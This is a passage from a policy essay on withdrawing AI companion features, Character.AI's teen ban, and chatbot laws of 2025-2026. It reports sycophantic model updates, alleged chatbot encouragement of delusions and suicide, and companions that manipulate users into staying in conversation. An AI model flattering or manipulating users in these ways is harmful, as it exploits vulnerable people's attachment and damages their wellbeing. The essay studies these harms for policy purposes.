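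A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of users who go without a feature while others have it. It is the best tool for detecting drift, because the company can compare people who have had ten updates with people who have had none. For a product with a million users, a 1% holdout would be 10,000 people. If a fifth of each group answered a loneliness questionnaire, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. That is as small as the benefit people got from leaving Facebook for six weeks.

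People in the holdout never had the feature, so continuing to withhold it causes them little distress. But a holdout only helps the company detect harm. The other 990,000 users still have the feature, and they may be attached to it by the time the company knows it was a mistake.

Engineers can also give each feature its own switch, so that a company could turn off a companion's voice, memory or unprompted messages without affecting the rest. This works well for features that are outside the model, such as a store of saved memories, but badly for anything the model has learned in training. OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company suspects that together they caused the trouble. Five switches give 32 combinations, and few companies will test them all.

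Even a switch that works may turn off the feature a user values most. Luka removed only one feature from Replika in 2023, and many users felt they had lost a partner.

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises the limits on a company's trial. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has run one for financial products since 2016. Each firm must have an exit plan for closing its test at any point without much harm to customers. A bank can usually end a trial by returning people's money, but the maker of an AI companion would have nothing equivalent to return. Its exit plan would need to say how it would look after users who were upset by the closure.

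### Closing Character.AI to teenagers

Character.AI decided to undo part of its release three years after opening to the public. On 29 October 2025, after news reports about suicidal teenagers and questions from regulators, it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this would affect about two million of Character.AI's 20 million users.

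The company gave 27 days' notice and reduced access in steps. It first limited under-18s to two hours a day, and told Fortune (2025) that the limit would fall over the following weeks. It also introduced age checks. Teenagers could still make images and, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*, read their old chats. The cut-off began in the United States on 24 November and then spread to other countries. As a substitute, the company offered Stories, in which users choose how a plot develops (TechRadar, *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*).

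Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that some children might feel as if a best friend or boyfriend had just died. She added that researchers had linked some suicidal behaviour to abrupt loss, and she asked the state to alert parents. The California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) listed crisis lines and free counselling services, but it was published on 24 November, one day before the deadline, so parents had little time to prepare.

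Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told KQED that the time limits were better than stopping at once, but that Character.AI should have weaned teenagers off more slowly and connected those in distress with clinicians. Character.AI said it had consulted experts in teenage online safety and given users lists of mental health resources and other forums for teenagers.

Torney's criticism is strongest for the heaviest users. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) mentions reports of teenagers spending up to seven hours a day on the platform. A two-hour limit would have cut such a teenager's use by five hours on the first day, but would not have affected somebody who chatted for 20 minutes. A fairer taper would cut each person's own use by, say, a quarter every week. But a seven-hour user would take eleven weeks to get below 20 minutes a day, during which the company would be supplying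 something it had decided was unsafe.

Little is known about how the ban affected these teenagers. "I cried over it for days," one wrote on Reddit, in a post quoted in Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025). *"Death" of a Chatbot* describes the ban as necessary but reports that several users called it "absolute hell". Such posts show that some teenagers suffered, but not how many, for how long, or whether the others were better off.

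Some teenagers also kept their access or went elsewhere. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, young people could easily sign up with a false age. Stricter checks can drive users away. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companions, stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared exposing personal information. Others in the study accepted sensible limits and a block on sexual material, but objected to losing emotional and creative support as well. A company with separate switches for these features could have tried that narrower restriction first, although Character.AI had already restricted romantic and mature conversations for teenagers and still concluded that open-ended chat itself was the problem.

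### What softens a withdrawal

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on withdrawals in general. It covers 30 cases between 2023 and 2026 in which a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI. In 20 of them, the company gave users no adequate explanation beforehand. In 22, it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, continued access to the old version, a refund or mental health support.

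For 19 of these events, Do and colleagues analysed seven million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. They used software to flag signs of distress, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as controls for wider shifts in mood. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% after an event, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would do so afterwards.

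The second estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The software may also have misclassified some posts about a companion's "death" as posts about the user's own death. Except for cases where people lost a companion completely, Do and colleagues included only changes that had provoked complaints, so the average change to a chatbot probably does less harm.

Do and colleagues' comparison of events is more useful for planning. The odds of a lonely post rose by 49% more where companies gave no practical help than where they gave some. This gap then shrank by almost 4% a day, which would close it in about ten days. That may mean that people recover quickly, or that the unhappiest stop posting. The gap may also reflect other differences between the companies, which the researchers couldn't rule out with only 19 events.

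They found less evidence that advance notice alone reduces the immediate distress, but they cite an experiment in which people who knew that an AI character was about to disappear felt less loss than people who didn't, especially among those who were strongly attached. Software companies have long given one another advance notice of changes. Wu explains that they are supposed to mark an old interface as obsolete, tell developers what to use instead, and only later remove the old one.

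Naito recommends a short overlap, during which users can choose between the old and new versions. This lets people move at their own pace and the company return to the old version if the new one fails. An overlap is better suited to changing a model's style than to fixing a dangerous fault. OpenAI would have been wrong to give a month's notice before withdrawing its sycophantic update, since every extra day would have done more harm.

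Exporting their chat history lets users keep their conversations, but it may not help them let go of the chatbot. Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, gave users their records when it shifted its focus to business customers. One person quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* kept feeding archives like these into new chatbots, watched each copy fail, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". The study found that people who thought a loss could be undone tended to keep trying to undo it, while those who accepted it as final were more likely to move on.

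A company that wants a reversible release has to keep its options open, but its users may cope better once they know that a withdrawn companion won't return. Luka and OpenAI both gave way to protests, so later protesters have good reason to hope. A company can reduce this problem by testing a withdrawal on a small group while it is still undecided, and announcing a general withdrawal only when it does not intend to reverse it.

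### When the company itself disappears

Character.AI's plan for November 2025 depended on a functioning company with staff to carry it out. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the company was bankrupt less than a year later. It isn't clear how much the loss of its teenage users contributed to the bankruptcy.

A bankruptcy can reopen the question of who gets users' chat histories, even if users thought it was settled. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a blog post by Brinsa that draws on a court filing, reports that one bidder offered $10 million for a package including an app and its users' chat histories, on the condition that the histories be transferred without asking users again. Character.AI had let teenagers keep their old chats as a kindness, but a company that keeps chats for teenagers to read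 can also sell them.

Commercial or organisational trouble caused 11 of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues collected, so an exit plan should cover business failure as well as a change of mind about the release. Embodied, which made a companion robot called Moxie for children aged five to ten, closed after a funding round collapsed. It released software intended to keep the robots' basic functions working without the company. That was generous to the children, but it also meant the product could no longer be recalled, much as a model can't be recalled once its weights are published.

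A company about to fail has little money for counsellors or a gradual shutdown. Many governments make the owners of nuclear power stations pay into a dismantling fund while the stations are still earning money. The maker of an AI companion could likewise set money aside for each user. At launch, it could also say how much notice it would give before shutting down, who would run the service during that time, and when it would delete users' records.

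### Giving a companion a memory

Long-term memory is a good test of these tools because it makes a companion more useful but also harder to leave. Suppose a company with a million users wants its companion to remember every conversation. Even without memory, 5% of users are dependent, meaning they want to cut down and can't. The company doesn't know that memory will make another 2% of users dependent within six months.

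The company could give memory to 20,000 randomly chosen users and compare them after six months with another 20,000 who don't have it. If a fifth of each group answered a questionnaire, the company would have about a 96% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 7%. It could instead give memory to everyone except 20,000 randomly chosen users, and would detect the harm just as soon. If it gave memory to everyone at once, it would have no comparison group and might attribute the rise to winter or to another update.

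Collingridge would have compared these plans by how long the company takes to find an error, how long it takes to correct it, and the control cost, which here includes distress. Suppose that taking memory away would badly upset a tenth of the people who have it, and that the company would refund each of them three months' subscription at $10 a month. (Some of the people upset would be the same people who had become dependent.)

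| | Trial with 20,000 users | Everyone except a holdout of 20,000 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the error | 6 months | 6 months | Unknown |
| Time to correct it | 1 month's notice | Perhaps 6 months, as with GPT-4o | 6 months or more |
| Extra people dependent after 6 months | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |
| People badly upset by the withdrawal | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Refunds if all users with memory get one | $0.6 million | $29.4 million | $30 million |

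Engineers could switch memory off in a day under any of these plans. The longer times in the table allow for protests, lost income and hesitation, all of which grow with the number of users.

The trial also makes 980,000 people wait six months for memory, which costs them about $12 million in benefits if memory is worth $2 a month to the average user. If the company thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of the harm, the trial would lead to 3,840 fewer cases of dependence on average than the release that keeps a holdout. Leaving aside refunds and distress, the trial would be worthwhile if one case were as bad as losing about $3,100, which is less than many people who have tried to break a habit would pay to be free of it.

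Design can also make the release easier to reverse. The company could store memories as text outside the model, so that it could remove them without retraining. From launch, it could also make memories fade after a month, because people will probably miss a long memory less if they never had one. Chai instead gave users a longer visible history and later cut it to the last 14 days, and they objected that they had wanted to return to older conversations. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes a companion in the form of a cloud with a built-in lifespan, so that the user knows from the beginning that it will end.

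Participants should know when the trial will end, though this would make it less realistic. People may hold back from a companion they expect to lose in six months, so the company would probably underestimate how attached ordinary users would become. The company should also repeat part of the trial when it changes the underlying model, since OpenAI found that saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse.

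A six-month trial would still be too short to show whether memory weakens friendships over five years. The company could release memory after a successful trial and keep a holdout group without it for five years. It might then discover the harm, but only after most of its users had confided in the companion for years. The holdout would also become less reliable as its members tried other products. If a third of them got a companion with memory elsewhere, and it affected them in the same way, the measured difference would shrink by a third.

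Competition makes this harder to sustain. A company that spends six months testing memory may lose its most eager users to a rival that doesn't. Character.AI called its ban more conservative than its peers' policies. Nine months after the ban took effect, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, reports that most of the safeguards failed in Common Sense Media's tests, and that the chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend. A teenager who had lost a companion on one platform could therefore look for another on a much larger one. Companies that agreed among themselves to wait might break competition law, so a government would probably have to impose any wait that binds them all.

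## Have the chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026 come in time?

The first American law on AI companions took effect in New York on 5 November 2025, about three years after ChatGPT opened to the public. Governments took far longer to regulate leaded petrol and social media. But by November 2025 most American teenagers had already tried an AI companion, and the strictest American rules don't start until 2027. The new laws protect children much more than adults, and few will produce good evidence of whether they work.

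### Which chatbots count

New York's 2025 law applies only to chatbots designed to simulate a lasting human relationship. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines such a chatbot as one that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts chatbots that do only two of these things, as well as systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help.

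California's first companion law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers more products than New York's. Its text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion by what it can do, including "meeting a user's social needs" and sustaining a relationship. It exempts business tools only if people use them solely for business. A man who asks ChatGPT for a spreadsheet formula and then tells it about his divorce is probably using a companion chatbot under California's law, but it is unclear whether he is under New York's. Fraser and colleagues want such assistants covered because many of the worst cases have involved them.

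New York's second law, S9051B, deals with this problem. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes almost every chatbot. A customer service or research bot is exempt only if it can't discuss anything else.

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine start in 2027. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. The House had passed a bill that would require chatbots to give children break reminders and crisis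 contacts. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors.

### Content, relationships and accountability

Fraser and colleagues sort the rules by what they control. "Locks and blocks" stop some people from using a chatbot or keep harmful content out of its replies. Relational measures limit how a chatbot behaves as a friend or partner. Accountability measures make companies report, submit to checks or answer in court.

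| Law | Starts | Access and content | Relationship features | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | November 2025 | Suicide protocol | Reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Attorney general can sue |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Suicide protocol; limits on sexual material for known minors | Notice if users might be misled; break reminders for known minors | Yearly reports from July 2027; users can sue |
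| Australian codes | March 2026 | Age checks or content filters, depending on risk | Few | Risk assessments and yearly reports to the regulator |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Age checks; crisis protocol for children | Time limits, no memory by default and no romance for children | Risk assessments; audits from 2029; harmed children can sue |
| New York S9051B | January 2027 | Age checks; no sexual or self-harm content for minors | No simulated relationship, flattery or long memory for minors | Attorney general can sue |

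Most of the early rules restrict access or block content. All twelve state laws require companies to detect suicidal users and refer them to help. Australia's industry-drafted codes require a company to assess how likely its chatbot is to produce pornography, self-harm material or instructions for violence. The company must check users' ages if the risk is high, but can filter the content instead if the risk is medium. MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at A$49.5 million.

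The Australian codes also bind sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where people download models. These sites must make their customers agree to follow Australian law. This is one of the few measures that apply to open-weight models, but it doesn't affect copies that people already have.

The most common relational measure is a notice that the chatbot isn't human. New York requires one at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Fraser and colleagues think such notices are worth having because they are cheap, but doubt that they do much, since people can grow attached to a chatbot even when they know it is software.

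SB 1119, California's second law, goes much further for under-18s. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, flattering the child excessively or discouraging breaks. Memory and push notifications are off by default. A child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings.

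New York's S9051B bans twelve chatbot features for minors, including flattery, personal opinions and any suggestion of a personal relationship. A chatbot also can't use what a minor has told it about their health or private life in an earlier session, or more than twelve hours before. California makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York doesn't. If a girl told a chatbot on Monday that she wanted to die, the New York rule, read literally, would stop the chatbot from using that remark when she came back on Tuesday.

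The European Union has no separate law on AI companions. Article 50 of its AI Act, due to apply from August 2026, requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator could try to use this ban against a companion that begs people to stay, but it would be difficult to prove that a few extra minutes of chat caused significant harm.

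China's rules on emotional dependence and virtual partners have been in force since July 2026. A government draft from December 2025 also called for a safety assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. This would make scrutiny depend on a service's size, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit does, but it would not cap growth.

### Little for adults

Once a company has checked that a New Yorker is over 18, S9051B lets it offer that person all twelve banned features. In California, SB 1119 leaves adults with two protections from SB 243: a suicide protocol, and a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. A companion that promised "one more thing" whenever an adult said goodbye would break neither state's companion laws. (A California company that doesn't determine its users' ages must give everyone the children's protections,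 but most will presumably prefer to check.)

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety. JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors for this reason. Other reasons to focus on minors are that legislators are more willing to restrict children's choices than adults' and that childhood is when people learn to make friends.

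The laws mostly don't cover adults, but the randomised trials tested adults, so researchers know more about chatbots' effects on adults than on minors. Adults have come to serious harm too, including the Belgian father who died after talking to a chatbot on Chai. JCOTS found documented emotional harms in both minors and adults.

It proposes some milder protections for everyone. Companies would have to make leaving a conversation easy, remind users to take a break every two hours, and offer a default version that flatters less and doesn't pose as a person. Someone who wanted a warmer or romantic version could create an account and choose it. That would take a devoted user a few minutes, and people who never asked for a companion would no longer get one by default. Virginia has not adopted these proposals, which JCOTS wrote for legislators to consider if they reintroduce two chatbot bills.

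### Are companions entrenched?

Fraser and colleagues argue that companion chatbots, unlike social media, "have not yet become fully entrenched", so there is still a short time to regulate them well. Adoption figures seem to count against this. JCOTS cites Pew Research Center surveys in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots, roughly a quarter of each group almost daily. In the surveys, 14% of adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support, which would be about 37 million people. In Britain, about a third of people surveyed by the AI Security Institute had used AI for emotional support in the previous year.

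But those figures measure use, and a widely used product can still be easy to change. General assistants are probably entrenched as tools, since so many people now work or study with them, but their behaviour as companions is less entrenched. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to teenagers within a month of saying it would. Some users suffered, but they couldn't stop either change.

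The industry hasn't been able to stop the laws either. California's Senate approved the final version of SB 1119 by 39 votes to none. Companies have had more success changing the details. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators made substantial changes at the industry's request, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

The claim that companions are not fully entrenched therefore seems right about the products, but it is less reassuring about the first children to use them. A child who turned 13 in the month ChatGPT launched will be 17 when California's main rules begin in July 2027, and 18 four months later. SB 1119 will come too late to do much for that child, but it could protect today's eight-year-olds for nearly a decade.

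### The case against the laws

Critics can fairly say that legislators acted on thin evidence. JCOTS accepts that there is little proof that any particular design feature causes emotional harm across a population, and that research on minors is limited. It still recommends legislation, arguing that some users have suffered extreme harm, and that the history of social media shows that voluntary promises achieve little and waiting for science delays action for years. This is a good argument for measures that impose little burden, such as a suicide protocol, but a weaker one for rules that take something useful away from most users.

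In May 2026, the Business Council, a lobby for New York employers, argued in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* that an earlier draft of S9051B would in effect cut minors off from increasingly essential tools, including educational ones. Employers have an interest in lighter rules, but the final law still has this problem. It bans chatbots from giving personal opinions or claiming a professional relationship. A chatbot may therefore break the law by telling a pupil which of two opening paragraphs it prefers, or by calling itself her tutor. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, also thinks the bans are too broad and poorly defined.

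A company that faces a fine of up to $25,000 per violation may decide to exclude minors. California's law gives companies another reason to do so, because those that exclude children avoid most of the law's duties. Fraser and colleagues worry less about excluding children from chatbots than from social media, since children could still use chatbots that have adequate safeguards. Children will have that option only if companies find it worthwhile to build such chatbots.

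Age checks burden adults. Under S9051B, an adult who wants a chatbot that remembers last week's conversation must first prove their age. About 8 million adults in New York State use chatbots, if the national rate applies there. If a face scan wrongly judged 2% of them to be minors, about 160,000 people would have to prove their age another way or accept the children's version. Some of them would be confiding about an illness or an affair and would especially want to stay anonymous.

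The law reduces this problem by requiring companies to delete the data after the check and to offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. California relies largely on a signal from the phone or computer that gives the user's age bracket instead of a birth date. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that people who use a chatbot through a web browser may need another check, and that the state's draft regulations would allow facial analysis. No method is likely to keep out a teenager who borrows a parent's phone.

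The free speech objection could matter most in the United States, because a court that accepted it could strike down an entire law. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's replies are speech, and whether users have a right to receive them even if they aren't. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. That decision doesn't bind other courts, and the companies later settled the case.

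Two Supreme Court decisions give mixed guidance on whether the laws would survive a free-speech challenge. In 2011 the court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. New York's ban on personal opinions looks vulnerable because it restricts what the chatbot says. A time limit or a memory setting would probably be easier to defend. JCOTS thought in August 2026 that it was too early to say whether companies would challenge the state laws on these grounds.

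### Suing after the harm

Attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a similar suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that they accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They allege that ChatGPT fed delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

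A lawsuit can succeed even if legislators never foresaw the product. Florida is relying on a law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, a type of law much older than chatbots. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under the state's rules on practising medicine, because a character named Emilie had presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Liability avoids the early half of the Collingridge dilemma because nobody has to predict the harm to make a company pay for it.

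Lawsuits also come late. OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT when the eight states sued. Lawsuits can still prevent harm if fear of them leads companies to change their products, and Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI and Character.AI strengthened their safety policies while facing several lawsuits. But the economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability deters companies poorly when they can't pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued for it. A company is unlikely to be sued, for example, because a teenager's friendships slowly faded.

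Shavell also pointed out that rules made in advance work badly when regulators know less about the risk than companies do, as is the case with chatbots. He concluded that governments often need both rules and liability. The two can support each other, because a court can use a rule to decide what the company should have done.

The new laws set different requirements for proving harm. California's SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation claim at least $1,000. SB 1119 lets a child sue only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Public prosecutors don't have to show any harm and can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation. A company that negligently left memory switched on for 100,000 children could therefore owe up to $500 million.

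Only the attorney general can sue under New York's 2025 law, although Fraser and colleagues write that victims can too. The New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* (2025) sets the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, which a large AI company could treat as a running cost.

### Finding out whether the laws work

SB 1119 has the most elaborate system of checks. A company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. It must also have an independent audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. But companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, and this exemption probably covers most makers of dedicated companion apps. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

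The audits are also narrow. An auditor can confirm that a company switched off memory for children without learning whether the children are better off. An earlier version of the bill, described in California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), might have helped independent researchers study this. It would have given them access to anonymised audit data and required the attorney general to publish a yearly report on industry trends. The committee expected that report to be expensive, and the final law includes neither measure.

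SB 243 will produce public data from July 2027, when companies must start reporting how often they refer users to crisis services. If the number doubles in a year, the chatbot may have gained users, become better at detecting distress, or made more people distressed. The reports won't show which, because the law limits them to the referral count and descriptions of the company's protocols.

California's legislature has shown that it can revise a law quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 less than a year after he signed SB 243. However, the first reports under SB 243 were not due for another ten months, so legislators changed the law without any data from it. They also seem to have left a gap, because SB 1119 deletes SB 243's specific duties towards known minors from January 2027, six months before most of the replacements begin. During those months, California's companion chatbot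 laws appear to require no break reminders for children.

S9051B requires no audit and has no review date or expiry clause. The attorney general can add to the list of banned features by regulation, which would let New York respond to a new kind of companion without another vote. But the law gives the attorney general no clear power to remove a feature if the ban turns out to be a mistake, so it is easier to tighten than to loosen.

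Australia gives its regulator, eSafety, more information. Under the codes, companies must report on their compliance every year and handle complaints. Fraser and colleagues favour this arrangement, though they disclose that one of them has an honorary advisory role with the regulator. eSafety has already learned from two companion services, Nomi and Chub AI, that they had no staff dedicated to trust and safety.

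On 25 November 2026 the Australian Parliament also passed a digital duty of care, a general obligation to prevent foreseeable harm. It requires written risk assessments every year (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). In October the lower house had amended the bill to cover chatbot conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence" in place of human relationships (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House*).

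Fraser and colleagues had argued for a duty of this kind because a general obligation can apply to products that don't exist yet. They also warned that companies will press for precise rules so that they know what they must do. They write that Britain set out to create a broad duty for online platforms and ended up with fairly specific requirements.

An expiry clause would force a legislature to look at the evidence, because the law would lapse unless legislators renewed it. But the law could also lapse for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The American ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 after Congress failed to renew it. A company that expects a law to expire may also put off redesigning its product. JCOTS suggests a scheduled review instead, with a report on the data after one year. By then, legislators could find faults in the wording and the reporting, but could not yet detect a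 change in how teenagers make friends. An expiry date seems better suited to the most speculative restrictions, such as New York's twelve-hour rule, than to suicide protocols, which few people would want to lose by accident.

Differences between states could provide better evidence than any single state's reports. Researchers could compare changes in teenagers' friendships and mental health in New York with changes over the same years in states without such a law, as Braghieri, Levy and Makarin did with colleges. The comparison would fail if companies applied the strictest state's rules to the whole country. Congress could also prevent the comparison by passing the SAFE BOTs Act, a House bill that would fund a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health but block states from passing their own laws on the same matters. Researchers would also need data on how teenagers were doing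 before the law, and in New York they have until 1 January 2027 to collect it.
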